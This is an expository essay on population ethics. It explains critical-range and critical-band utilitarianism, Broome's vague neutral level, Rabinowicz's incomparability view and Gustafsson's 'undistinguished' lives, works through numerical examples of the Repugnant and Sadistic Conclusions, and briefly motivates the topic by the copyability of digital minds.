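# Critical-range utilitarianism, the neutral range and the creation of digital minds

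## Ranking populations of different sizes with a range of critical levels

Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics, studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. One of its central questions is whether creating a life that is only slightly good for the one who lives it makes the world better. The question is pressing if there are or will be digital minds, meaning computer-based systems with welfare of their own, because anyone who can run one such system can probably run many copies. A mistake about the value of one slightly good life would then recur with every copy.

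A *welfare level* is a number for how good a whole life is for the being who lives it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for that being. *Mere addition* means adding a life while leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged. Two outcomes are *incomparable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. If two outcomes are equally good, slightly improving one makes it better than the other, but two incomparable outcomes can remain incomparable after a slight improvement to one of them.

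### The total view and a single critical level

The simplest way to rank populations is by the sum of their welfare, as the total view does. On this view, adding a life with welfare above zero without affecting anyone else is always an improvement. But a million lives at welfare level 100 sum to 100 million, while 1.1 billion lives at 0.1 sum to 110 million, so the second population is better. This illustrates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

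Blackorby and Donaldson's *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984) proposed subtracting a fixed number c, the critical level, from each life's welfare before summing. The value of a population is then Σ(w − c), where w is the welfare of each life. With c at 0, this is the total view. With c at 4, adding a life at 4 leaves the world equally good, adding one at 5 improves it by 1, and adding one at 2 makes it worse by 2. Lives at 0.1 count for −3.9 each, so no number of them can outweigh a population of excellent lives. The subtraction affects the value of creating lives but gives no reason to end them, because someone who already exists at 2 stays in the sum whatever happens, and killing that person only lowers their lifetime welfare.

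A positive critical level has its own ugly consequence, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion: some population of bad lives is better than some larger population of lives that are good for those who live them. With c still at 4, one life at −1 counts for −5, while three lives at 2 count for −6 in total, so the population with the bad life is better. This happens for any positive c, because each good life below the critical level counts as negative, and enough of them add up to a lower total than the bad life.

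In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Hilary Greaves describes the resulting dilemma. On any critical-level view, a large enough population of lives barely above the critical level is better than any given population of excellent lives. If the level is close to zero, this is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. It is easier to accept if the level is high enough that a life just above it is clearly good, but then the mere addition of quite decent lives makes the world worse, and the Sadistic Conclusion applies to better and better lives as the level rises.

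### An interval in place of a level

Critical-range utilitarianism still subtracts a critical level c from each individual's welfare w, but it uses a range of critical levels instead of a single one. For example, the range might be the open interval (0, 4), which contains every number strictly between 0 and 4. Population X is better than population Y if and only if X has the greater sum Σ(w − c) at every c in the range. If X has the greater sum at some values of c and the smaller sum at others, the two populations are incomparable. When the populations are the same size, c cancels out and the comparison depends only on total welfare, as before.

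Suppose one population has a single life at 5 and another has three lives at 2. When c is near 0, the sums are about 5 and 6, so the three lives have the higher sum. When c is near 4, the sums are about 1 and −6, so the single life does. The order reverses at c = 0.5, which makes the populations incomparable. If the single life were at 7 instead, the sums would be about 7 and 6 near c = 0, and about 3 and −6 near c = 4. The difference between the sums changes linearly with c, so a population with the higher sum near both ends of the range has the higher sum throughout. The life at 7 is therefore better than the three at 2.

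The mere addition of a life at w changes the sum by w − c. This makes the world better if w is 4 or more and worse if w is 0 or less. If w is strictly between 0 and 4, the new world is incomparable with the original. It is odd that adding a life at exactly 0 makes the world worse, since such a life is not bad for anyone. When several lives are added together, the result depends on their average, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) pointed out in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*. Adding one life at −10 and another at 12 is therefore equivalent to adding two lives at 1, and the result is incomparable with adding nobody, although adding the life at −10 alone would have made the world worse.

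The interval does well on the two conclusions that count against rival views. In the earlier example of a million lives at 100 and 1.1 billion at 0.1, the larger population has the higher value when c is near 0 (110 million to 100 million) but the lower value when c is near 4 (roughly −4.3 billion to 96 million). So the larger population is not better, and no increase in its size could make it better. The interval only partly avoids the problem, though, because the million excellent lives are better than 900 million lives at 0.1 but stop being better once the larger population passes a billion.

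The interval (0, 4) avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because the sums near c = 0 are almost plain totals, so a population of bad lives can never have a higher sum than a population of good ones at every c in the interval. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, proved a general condition for avoiding both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions while ensuring that adding good lives never makes the world worse. For an interval, the condition is that the lower end is at or below zero and the upper end is above it. The interval (0, 4) only just qualifies. With (1, 5) the Sadistic Conclusion returns, because one life at −0.1 has a higher sum than three lives at 0.1 at every c in the interval. At the lower end the sums are −1.1 and −2.7, and the gap grows as c rises. The condition also allows a lower end below zero, but then adding a slightly bad life no longer makes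 the world worse.

An interval of critical levels gives less guidance than a single level. Blackorby and colleagues imagined 24 units of income shared equally among a population of any size, with each person's welfare equal to 1 minus the reciprocal of their income. With a single critical level of 1/4, the best population size is nine, and with a level of 3/4 it is three. With the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, no size from three to nine is worse than any other available size, so the theory offers no way to choose among them.

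They also described a problem for anyone who chooses in stages. Suppose that x is better than z, while y is incomparable with both. Someone may pass over x now in order to choose between y and z later, and then pick z because y is not better than z. That person ends up with something worse than what they turned down. Using one critical level throughout would prevent this, but it would mean abandoning the interval.

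### How the range arose, and whether its authors preferred it

The range came out of an exchange with the philosopher John Broome. In 1992 Broome used the dilemma about low and high levels to object to critical-level utilitarianism, and argued that any single level is hard to identify and justify. *The Value of Living* (Blackorby and Donaldson 1992), a comment in the same journal issue, replied with a version of the theory that replaced the single level with an interval and left some populations unranked. Parfit had suggested something similar earlier.

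Walter Bossert then joined them for the 1996 paper, which proved that their proposal, the interval rule, is the only one that meets four conditions. First, comparisons between populations of equal size go by total welfare (or by a sum of suitably transformed welfare levels). Second, for any population there is a bounded set of welfare levels at which adding one life leaves the new population unranked against the original. Third, this set is the same for every population. Fourth, if each addition in a series leaves the population unranked against the one before it, the final population is unranked against the first.

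Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson originally called utilitarianism with a range of critical levels "incomplete critical-level utilitarianism". In *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* (1997), they identified the intervals that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. By their 2005 book, *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics*, they had switched to "critical-band utilitarianism", a label that Broome had introduced in 1996.

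Their case for an incomplete ranking was modest. They argued that if the critical level is too low, larger numbers of people can make up for a lower quality of life, while a level that is too high implies that people should prevent perfectly satisfactory lives. Requiring a single level is therefore "perhaps, too strong a demand", and an interval softens the sharp cutoff. They added that judgments about population size are difficult, and that a ranking can leave some of them open and still be fully rational.

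They left the added lives unranked instead of calling them equally good because equality can hold at one welfare level at most. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 1 left the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same person at level 3 did too. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good. But the same people exist in both, and one of them is better off in the second while nobody is worse off, so the second is better. According to the intuition of neutrality, adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse over a range of welfare levels, so anyone drawn to it needs some relation other than equality.

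A year after their interval paper appeared, the three economists recommended a single critical level above zero, rather than an interval, in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997). They defended the same position at length in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) and accepted the Sadistic Conclusion as a consequence of it.

The 2001 argument relies on a condition called existence independence. Under this condition, the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on whether people the choice does not affect, such as the long dead, ever existed. No complete ranking that meets this condition and a few basic ones can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. The authors thought independence mattered more than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. They also noted that the Sadistic Conclusion is not a concern when an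 available option has average welfare above the critical level, since that option is better than any with average welfare below it.

But the 2001 paper compared only complete rankings, so its argument does not count against the interval. Critical-range utilitarianism with (0, 4) satisfies existence independence and avoids both conclusions, but it gives up completeness. In 2001 Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson were still defending a single positive level. A single level has one advantage over the range, which they had noted in 1996. Because it gives a complete ranking, it keeps anyone who chooses in stages out of the trap with x, y and z.

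### Endpoints and gaps

For about three decades, most writers treated "critical band" and "critical range" as two names for one theory. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) showed in *The structure of critical sets* that the usual definitions differ. In critical-band utilitarianism, X is at least as good as a population Y of another size if X's sum is at least as great as Y's at every critical level c in the interval. Critical-range utilitarianism requires X's sum to be strictly greater at every c.

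The band and range views differ at the endpoints of the interval. If the interval is [0, 2], endpoints included, adding a life at 2 changes the sum by 2 − c, which is zero at c = 2 and positive for every other c in the interval. The band view counts the addition as an improvement because the sum never falls and almost always rises. On the range view, the tie at c = 2 makes the two populations incomparable.

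An open interval excludes its endpoints, so the theories coincide and the claims about (0, 4) don't depend on which definition one adopts. Bossert and colleagues also gave a reason to favour open intervals: if adding a life at some level has no value in itself, the same should be true of a life at a level very close by. A closed interval violates this principle at its endpoints. The argument is only as strong as the intuition behind it, and they presented it as no more than plausible.

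The *critical set* is the set of welfare levels at which an added life makes the new population incomparable with the old one. An argument that goes back to the 1996 paper shows that this set must be an interval, with no gaps. The argument assumes only transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) and monotonicity (raising someone's welfare while lowering nobody's gives an outcome at least as good).

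Suppose that 1 and 3 belong to the critical set but 2 does not. Then the world with an added life at 2 is comparable with the original world. If it is at least as good as the original, then by monotonicity and transitivity so is the world with an added life at 3, which contradicts the assumption that 3 is in the set. If instead the original is at least as good as the world with a life at 2, then by the same reasoning it is at least as good as the world with a life at 1, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is in the set. So 2 must be in the set as well. The interval has limits at both ends if, at some very low level, the original world is at least as good as the world with the added life and, at some very high level, the world with the added life is at least as good as the original.

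The theorem determines the shape of the critical set but not its width. It also assumes that the set contains at least two levels. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, challenge this assumption with an argument from risk.

Suppose two lotteries determine who exists, and everyone who exists has welfare 2. In the first, there is an even chance that Ann, Bea and Cal all exist or that Ann exists alone. In the second, there is an even chance that Ann and Bea exist or that Ann and Cal do. Each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries and the same welfare if they exist, so the lotteries seem equally good. If Ann's welfare were very slightly higher in the first lottery, that lottery should be better. But with critical levels in the interval (0, 4), each possible population in the first lottery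 would still be incomparable with each in the second, so the first lottery would be better although none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the second.

Lederman and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called Negative Dominance, and they prove that it and their other conditions together shrink the interval to a single point. A defender of the range can reject the axiom. The first lottery is ahead at a low c because of the possible population of three, and at a high c because of the possible population of one. It is therefore ahead at every c even though no single outcome is, which is to be expected on a theory that defines "better" as "ahead at every c".

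## Broome's vague neutral level and Rabinowicz's defence of incomparability

The interval rule determines which populations are better than others, but it leaves open how to understand an added life that falls inside the interval. Broome and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz disagree about this, though both are attracted to what Broome called the intuition of neutrality. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome wrote that "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral", and he meant across many welfare levels, not just at one. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people.

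The intuition that adding a person is neutral applies only to some lives. Adding a miserable life makes the world worse, and adding a superb one may make it better. Broome calls the levels of wellbeing in between the neutral range, where an addition makes the world neither better nor worse. This claim is about the value of outcomes and leaves open what anyone ought to do.

Broome pointed out in *Should We Value Population?* (2005) that much ordinary policy analysis relies on the intuition. When economists value safer roads, they count the longer lives of the people saved but not the welfare of the descendants those people go on to have, although it adds up to far more. Leaving the descendants out makes sense if their existence is neutral.

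"Neutral" cannot mean "equally good", though, because adding a person can leave the world equally good at no more than one welfare level, as the case of the same person added at 1 or at 3 showed. That argument relies on the transitivity of equal goodness. Being neither better nor worse is not transitive, so the argument does not refute the intuition if the enlarged worlds are incomparable with the original.

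Broome rejected the reading of neutrality as incomparability. He objected that it makes neutrality greedy, that it cannot be combined with vague boundaries, and that it is ad hoc. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answered all three objections.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome thought greediness was the most serious problem. Suppose that in world A, Adam has welfare 3 and Eve has 4, while in world C, Adam and Eve both have 3 and a third person, Cain, also exists at 3. Moving from A to C combines a loss for Eve with a supposedly neutral addition, and a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad overall. But at critical level c, A's sum is 7 − 2c and C's is 9 − 3c, so C minus A is 2 − c. If the critical levels lie strictly between 0 and 4, C has the higher sum when c is below 2 and the lower sum when c is above 2. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the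 move to C doesn't count as a worsening despite Eve's loss.

The problem would remain without the formula. Consider world B, (3, 4, 1), which is A with Cain added at 1. C contains the same people as B, with more total welfare and more equality, so C is better than B. If A were at least as good as C, A would then be better than B. But A is not better than B, because B only adds a life within the neutral range. So A is neither better than C nor equally good. Any theory that has a range of neutral levels and ranks C above B therefore implies that Cain's existence cancels Eve's loss.

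The formula shows how large a loss or gain added lives can neutralise. Cain contributes 3 − c, which runs from 3 down to −1 across the range. Subtracting Eve's 1 gives a total that runs from 2 down to −2, so it still changes sign. In general, n added lives at 3 can neutralise any loss to other people smaller than 3n, and any gain smaller than n.

If enough people are added, the existing people can suffer large losses and the two worlds can still be incomparable. In an example of Rabinowicz's, two people at 30 and 40 both fall to 3 while a hundred new people come into existence at 3. The original world's sum is 70 − 2c and the new world's is 306 − 102c, so the difference is 236 − 100c, which changes sign at c = 2.36. The worlds are incomparable even though the original two people lose 64 units in total. Rabinowicz noted that the argument through an intermediate world is weaker here. It requires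 that a hundred gains of 2 outweigh losses of 27 and 37, and someone who gives extra weight to large individual losses could deny that.

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, sharpened the objection into what he calls Maximal Greediness. In his example, a good population of a thousand people at 100 is ahead of a terrible one of a thousand people at −100 by 200,000 at every c. The good population then gains 70,000 people at 1, whose lives contain a little happiness and nothing bad. They contribute 70,000 × (1 − c), which is close to −210,000 when c is near 4. At those values of c the enlarged good population falls behind, so it is no longer better than the terrible one, although nothing bad has happened to anyone in it.

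Moving the range doesn't help, because wherever it lies, it includes some lives that contain only good things or only bad ones. If it includes lives with slight suffering and nothing good, enough such lives can stop a terrible population from being worse than a wonderful one.

Rabinowicz replied that Broome's objection conflates two senses of "neutral". In the stronger sense, a neutral change leaves the world exactly as good as it was, so combining it with a bad change should give a bad result. In the weaker sense, a neutral change on its own makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a life within the range is neutral only in the weaker sense, because the new world is incomparable with the old one rather than equally good. This kind of neutrality doesn't prevent the addition from offsetting other changes.

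Qizilbash defends the same distinction in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*. He points out that Broome, in his 2012 book on climate change, makes the absence of greediness part of the intuition. Broome takes the intuition to imply that an outcome is better overall if it is better for the people who already exist and everyone added has welfare within the range. This is much stronger than the claim that adding people with welfare in some range makes the world neither better nor worse.

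The distinction makes the range consistent, but it gives up what made the intuition useful. Broome's example was global warming, which will kill enormous numbers of people and will also change how many people ever live. Neutrality seemed to let us ignore the change in numbers and call global warming bad because of the deaths. If neutrality is greedy, the change in numbers will probably make global warming neither good nor bad overall, despite the deaths. Even working out the costs and benefits of a tax reform would be pointless, because taxes affect the population too. Broome found this absurd and so rejected the intuition.

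### One neutral level with no precise location

Broome's formula is so close to the range view's that Thornley classifies Broome's theory as a critical-range view, with the range understood as a range of indeterminacy. Broome nevertheless rejects the intuition of neutrality. He holds that there is a single neutral level, ν, and that the value of a population is Σ(w − ν), so adding a life above ν improves the world and adding one below ν makes it worse. The level is vague, however, much as there is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain.

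Broome reasons about vague terms using supervaluation, in which he considers every admissible way of making a term precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. If ν could be anywhere in (0, 4), one population is definitely better than another exactly when it has the greater sum at every level in the interval, which is also the range view's test for "better".

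The theories disagree about the remaining cases. Suppose someone adds a life at 2. On the range view, this definitely does not make the world better or worse. On Broome's view, it is indeterminate whether the addition makes the world better, and also indeterminate whether it makes the world worse. The addition makes the world better if ν is below 2 and worse if ν is above 2, and there is no fact about whether ν is above or below 2.

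Broome grants that vagueness is just as greedy as incomparability. If the neutral level is vague, it is indeterminate whether (3, 3, 3) is better than (3, 4), and whether 102 people at 3 are better than the pair at 30 and 40. In Thornley's example, it also becomes indeterminate whether the enlarged good population is better than the terrible one. Broome replies that he never offered vagueness as an account of neutrality, so his theory doesn't make neutrality greedy.

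That defence answers the complaint about the word "neutral" but does not change the verdicts. Rabinowicz asked why it should be more credible that the value of global warming is indeterminate than that a warmed world is incomparable with an unwarmed one. Broome himself had concluded in 2005 that, without the intuition of neutrality, we are not entitled to assume that global warming is bad just because it will kill millions. Greediness is therefore a poor reason to prefer Broome's theory to Rabinowicz's.

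Both theories also retain a weaker form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Compare adding one life at −1 with adding three lives at 2. The bad life contributes −1 − c and the good lives contribute 6 − 3c. The good lives contribute much more when c is near 0, but when c is near 4 they contribute about −6 and the bad life about −5. On the range view the two additions are therefore incomparable, and on Broome's view it is indeterminate which is better. Most people would expect adding the three good lives to be definitely better.

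### Vague boundaries and the collapsing principle

Broome's second objection was meant to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. The edges of any neutral range are presumably vague. Suppose a life at 2 is definitely inside the range and a life at 4 is a borderline case, so it is indeterminate whether adding it improves the world. Adding the life at 4 still definitely does not make the world worse, because a life at 4 is better than a life at 2, and adding a life at 2 definitely does not make the world worse.

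This combination violates what Broome calls the collapsing principle. According to the principle, if it is definitely false that y is better than x, but not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The reasoning is that x might be better while y could not be, which seems enough to put x ahead. Applied to the life at 4, the principle implies that the addition is an improvement, so 4 is not a borderline level. A range with vague edges therefore cannot contain a definitely neutral level. Since the edges are plainly vague, Broome concluded that no level is definitely neutral and that the apparent incomparability is vagueness throughout.

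Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that the principle is equivalent to a symmetry condition, which says that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. Carlson (2004) had already given counterexamples to the principle in *Broome's Argument against Value Incomparability*. In one of them, two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that only one has rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher. If it counts, the skilled philosopher is better, and if it doesn't, the two are equally good. So it is indeterminate whether the skilled philosopher is better, but definite that the other is not better. Rabinowicz argued that adding a life at the edge of the range is a similar case, because the comparison depends only on whether a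 single feature counts as an improvement.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter from 2021, Broome has since accepted that the principle is not true in every case. The philosopher Luke Elson convinced him with an example about choosing a holiday destination. Elson prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to China and France implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

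Broome replies that Elson's example is contrived and that the collapsing principle may still hold in common cases, where it would be some evidence for vagueness. Such evidence is much weaker than a proof that incomparability is impossible. Gustafsson, in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, argues that the principle need not produce contradictions but is still somewhat implausible. A range can have vague edges and still contain levels that are definitely neutral.

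### Parity and the charge of being ad hoc

Standard examples of incomparability involve a clash of values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. Love and patriotism are so different that neither option seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. Broome saw no such clash in adding a person, because whatever value people have, the larger world has more of it. He thought that calling the worlds incomparable without explaining why looked like "a fudge".

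Rabinowicz's explanation starts from a theory of value on which one thing is better than another if and only if everyone is required to prefer it. Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. (The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced the term "parity", but she defines it differently.) Rabinowicz then treats each critical level in the range as giving a permissible way to rank worlds. Someone who sets the level at 1 will prefer (3, 3, 3) to (3, 4), and someone who sets it at 3 will prefer (3, 4). Since both preferences are permissible, the worlds are on a par. People may also base their preferences on part of the range and have no preference between some worlds. The resulting ranking is the one Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed in 1996, but Rabinowicz interprets it differently.

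Rabinowicz thinks this is an advantage over Broome's theory. If there is only one neutral level, there is only one permissible ranking of worlds, even if it is indeterminate which one. He finds that dogmatic, since reasonable people could set the threshold for a worthwhile addition in different places. In a published reply that Qizilbash quotes, Broome answered that opposite preferences can both be fine in matters of taste, but that this is implausible in moral matters. Qizilbash suggests that public morality may require some preferences and leave others open, including preferences about whether to have a child.

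But Broome had asked for an explanation, and Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that Rabinowicz did not supply one. The different preferences correspond to different critical levels, but that doesn't explain why more than one level is permissible. Opposite preferences are usually permissible because there are reasons on both sides. Adding a good life doesn't seem to make the world worse in any respect, so it is unclear what reason there is to prefer the smaller world. Treating each critical level as a separate dimension of value doesn't help either. Nebel compares the levels to pundits, whose rating of one president above another is not itself a respect in which the first president is better.

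Qizilbash argues that parity doesn't require a clash of values. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one may be on a par even if only pleasure matters, because they realise that value in such different ways. But it isn't obvious that a world with one more person differs from the original in a similar way. Nebel's criticism seems right, but it doesn't favour Broome, because Nebel argues that Broome's view is ad hoc too. Nebel thinks "better" is vague only where several dimensions of value are involved, so Broome also needs the dimensions that he denies to Rabinowicz. As an alternative, Rabinowicz suggested that lives in the range are neither good nor bad for the people living them, and Gustafsson has developed a view of that kind.

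### Vagueness and choosing in stages

Because the collapsing principle is in doubt, Broome relies mainly on other arguments. One is that incomparability seems to come in degrees. A life at 3.9 appears closer to being a worthwhile addition than a life at 0.1 does. Vagueness accounts for this, because adding the life at 3.9 is an improvement under almost every admissible value of ν, and adding the life at 0.1 is an improvement under almost none. On the range view, both additions are neither better nor worse. Broome admits that a defender of incomparability could explain the degrees in another way, so he treats the argument as inconclusive.

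His other argument concerns the trap that Blackorby and colleagues described for people who choose in stages. Broome discusses it using Sartre's student, but it applies equally to added lives. Suppose someone declines to add a life at 3 and later agrees to add a life at 2. If both additions are incomparable with adding nobody, each choice is permissible, yet the person ends up with a worse world than the one they turned down.

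Vagueness implies that the person definitely made a mistake, though it may be indeterminate which choice it was. If ν is below 3, declining the life at 3 was a mistake, and if ν is above 2, adding the life at 2 was a mistake. Every possible value of ν meets at least one of these conditions.

Rabinowicz's own diagnosis is that the choices reveal that the person prefers no addition to the life at 3, and the life at 2 to no addition. Since everyone must prefer the life at 3 to the life at 2, these preferences are circular and therefore impermissible. Broome objects that the person may have changed their mind between the two choices, and that changing one's mind is not generally wrong.

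Broome's account explains the mistake better, but it gives the person little help in avoiding it. He denies that declining the life at 3 makes it definitely wrong to add the life at 2 later. In *Weighing Lives* he had conceded that the choice between vagueness and incomparability "does not make much difference in practice". If two options are incomparable, it is false that anyone ought to choose one over the other. If it is indeterminate which is better, it is also indeterminate which one anyone ought to choose, and Broome thought it just as hard to decide how to choose in that case.

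## Gustafsson's undistinguished lives and Thornley's objections

On the range view, adding bad lives is not always worse than adding good ones, as in the case of one life at −1 and three lives at 2. Nebel named this the Weak Sadistic Conclusion in 2015. It holds however bad the bad lives are. With the range (0, 4), adding one life at −10 is not worse than adding five lives at 1, because the five add less value when c is above 3.75. Similarly, adding a thousand lives at −100 is not worse than adding 35,000 lives at 1.

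Rabinowicz traced the problem to a gap between what is good for a person and what improves the world. A life at 1 is good for the person who lives it, but adding it doesn't make the world better. The total view has no such gap, because it holds that a life makes the world better exactly when it is good for the person who lives it, and worse exactly when it is bad for them. Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, tried to restore this link between personal value and the value of the world while keeping the range. He thought that without it we lose the obvious explanation of why a happy life makes the world better, which is that it is good for the person who lives it.

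### A fourth category of value

Philosophers usually assume that anything with value is good, bad or neutral. Gustafsson argues that this is false if incomparability is possible. Suppose that x is incomparable with something neutral. If x were good, it would be better than the neutral thing. If x were bad, it would be worse, and if x were neutral, the two would be equally good. So x is not good, bad or neutral, and Gustafsson calls it *undistinguished*. (The philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell suggested "meh".)

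Gustafsson (2023) gives a later and more general argument in *The possibility of undistinguishedness*. If we take something neutral in every respect, improve it in one respect and worsen it in another, and the two respects have no common measure, the result should sometimes be incomparable with the original and therefore undistinguished. He also gives everyday examples, such as a day that is neither good nor bad and might still have been neither if it had gone slightly better. A neutral day would have become good with the same improvement, so this day must be undistinguished. The example makes a middle band plausible, though anyone who shares Broome's view of vagueness can say that the slightly better day is a borderline case of a good day.

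Two different welfare levels can't both be neutral, because one is better than the other, but undistinguished levels can differ in value. Gustafsson therefore treats every level in the critical range as undistinguished for the person, every level above it as good and every level below it as bad. The *personal neutral range*, the set of levels at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, is then the same as the critical range. A life at 1 is still better for someone than a life at 0.5, but it is no longer good for them. Zero is now the bottom of the range, not the level of a neutral life. Five lives at 1 are still incomparable with one life at −10, but this isn't sadistic, because the lives at 1 no longer count as good.

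Gustafsson represents each life as an arrow with two components, goodness and undistinguishedness. One population is better than another only if its lead in goodness exceeds the difference in undistinguishedness. For the range (0, 4), we can measure goodness from the midpoint, 2, and give each life 2 units of undistinguishedness. The five lives at 1 then have a total goodness of −5 and a total undistinguishedness of 10, while the life at −10 has a goodness of −12 and an undistinguishedness of 2. The five lives lead by 7 in goodness, but the difference in undistinguishedness is 8, so the populations are incomparable. To extend the theory to risky choices, we can multiply the arrows by probabilities and add them up.

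### Whether any life is exactly neutral

Gustafsson's theory ranks populations exactly as the ordinary range view does and differs only in its account of what is good for people, so whether it improves on that view depends on whether the account is believable. The theory requires that no life be exactly neutral. If one were, a tiny pleasure would make it good and a tiny pain would make it bad. Given the link between personal good and the value of the world, enough of these barely good lives would be better than any population of excellent ones, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

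Gustafsson therefore reviews philosophers' definitions of a neutral life. Broome defines it as a life in which every moment is neutral. Gustafsson replies that having been alive at all may be an undistinguished component of every life. Since all lives share this component, it wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but it would prevent even the most uneventful life from being neutral. Arrhenius defines a neutral life as one that contains nothing good and nothing bad. Gustafsson grants that such a life is neither good nor bad, but says that calling it neutral assumes that good, bad and neutral are the only categories.

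On another definition, a neutral life is exactly as good for someone as never having lived. Critics usually object that a person who never lives has no welfare level to compare. Gustafsson adds that even if the comparison makes sense, every life may be better than, worse than or incomparable with never existing. A life of permanent unconsciousness may be bad, and if only sentient beings matter morally, it has no relevant value for anyone.

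Gustafsson says that lives whose duration or degree of consciousness shrinks towards zero would still have the undistinguished component. This is true only if any consciousness, however faint, is enough for a life to have that component.

These replies show that we can accept the standard definitions without accepting neutral lives, but not that neutral lives are impossible. Several of the replies also rely on the shared component, for which Gustafsson offers little independent support. Rabinowicz's *Getting Personal* (2022) develops a similar reinterpretation of the neutral range but allows lives that are exactly neutral.

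On Gustafsson's theory with the range (0, 4), a billion lives at 4.1 are better than a million lives at 100. He doesn't find this repugnant, because lives that are barely good are still far better than any bad life. This defence needs a wide range, but a wider range contains more lives, and he has to deny that any of them are good for the people living them. A contented life with a few modest pleasures and no pain may fall inside the range, and many people would call that life good.

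Gustafsson also uses the fourth category to answer Broome's complaint about greediness. Broome inferred that an addition is neutral from the fact that it makes the world neither better nor worse. Gustafsson rejects the inference because the addition may instead be undistinguished, and undistinguished additions can be expected to offset gains and losses. He argues that the intuition of neutrality requires this category. Suppose that Adam's existing at level 1 and his existing at level 3 are both neither good nor bad in themselves. His existing at 3 is better than his existing at 1, and anything better than a neutral thing is good. His existing at 1 therefore can't be neutral, since his existing at 3 would then be good.

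Gustafsson's answer, like Rabinowicz's distinction between two senses of "neutral", explains why added lives can offset losses to other people but doesn't stop them from doing so.

### One range for moments and one for lives

Adding up welfare within a life creates the same problem as adding it up across people. If a life is as good as the sum of its moments, a long enough life of moments that are barely not bad is better than any excellent life. Gustafsson avoids this with a critical range for moments, but on its own that range also has the bad implication that a large enough population of lives that last a few seconds, and are barely good throughout, is better than any other population.

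Widening the range for moments doesn't solve this. Gustafsson notes that some short periods clearly made his own life better, but he can't believe that enough lives consisting only of such a period would be better than any population whatever. He therefore uses two ranges, one for moments and one for lives. The value of a life is

Σ(w − w_T) × duration − w_L,

where w is the level of welfare during each period of the life, w_T is a critical level for moments and w_L is a critical level for lives. A life is good if this value is positive for every combination of w_T and w_L in their ranges, bad if it is negative for every combination, and otherwise undistinguished. (It would be neutral if the value were always zero, but that can't happen when either range contains more than one level.) To compare populations, we add up the values of their lives and check whether one has the greater total for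 every combination.

Suppose that w_T lies in (0, 1), w_L lies in (0, 4) and we measure time in hours. A two-hour life at level 1.5 has a value between −3 and 3, so it is undistinguished although every moment in it is good. A 1,000-hour life at the same level has a value between 496 and 1,500, so it is good. A life at this level is good if it lasts at least eight hours.

The dual theory has a cost that Gustafsson acknowledges. Compare one life of 1,000 hours at −1 with 700 two-hour lives at 1.5. When w_T is near 1 and w_L is near 4, the long life has a value of about −2,004 and the short lives have a total of about −2,100. The 700 lives contain only good moments, yet they are not better than the miserable one. Gustafsson's response is that very short lives with a moderate amount of good in them are not good overall, and that once we accept this, the result shouldn't seem strange or repugnant.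 (The published article said that it "should", and a corrigendum reversed the word.)

### Small differences and lives of equal length

Thornley's objections concern what lives contain, so calling some lives undistinguished doesn't answer them. For example, his case of Maximal Greediness still applies because relabelling the 70,000 barely happy lives doesn't change the ranking.

Another of his objections uses lives that consist of a minute of dreamless sleep and some period of happiness. Suppose that one second of happiness leaves such a life inside the critical range, while two seconds put it above the range. At critical levels near the top of the range, a two-second life counts as positive and a one-second life counts as negative. A single two-second life is therefore not worse than any number of one-second lives, even a trillion, which would contain vastly more happiness and no suffering.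 If the range sits lower, the view can also imply that a trillion lives with one second of suffering are not worse than a single life with two.

A single critical level does even worse here. If the level is 4, one life at 4.01 is better than any number of lives at 3.99. With the range (0, 4), two lives at 3.99 are already incomparable with one at 4.01. Gustafsson's remarks about very short lives also suggest the reply that it isn't so odd to deny that one second of happiness makes a life good. But the top of the range has to fall somewhere, and in the dual example it falls at eight hours for lives at 1.5. So no number of lives one second shorter is better than one eight-hour life. The brevity of the shorter lives can't explain this, because the eight-hour life is almost as brief.

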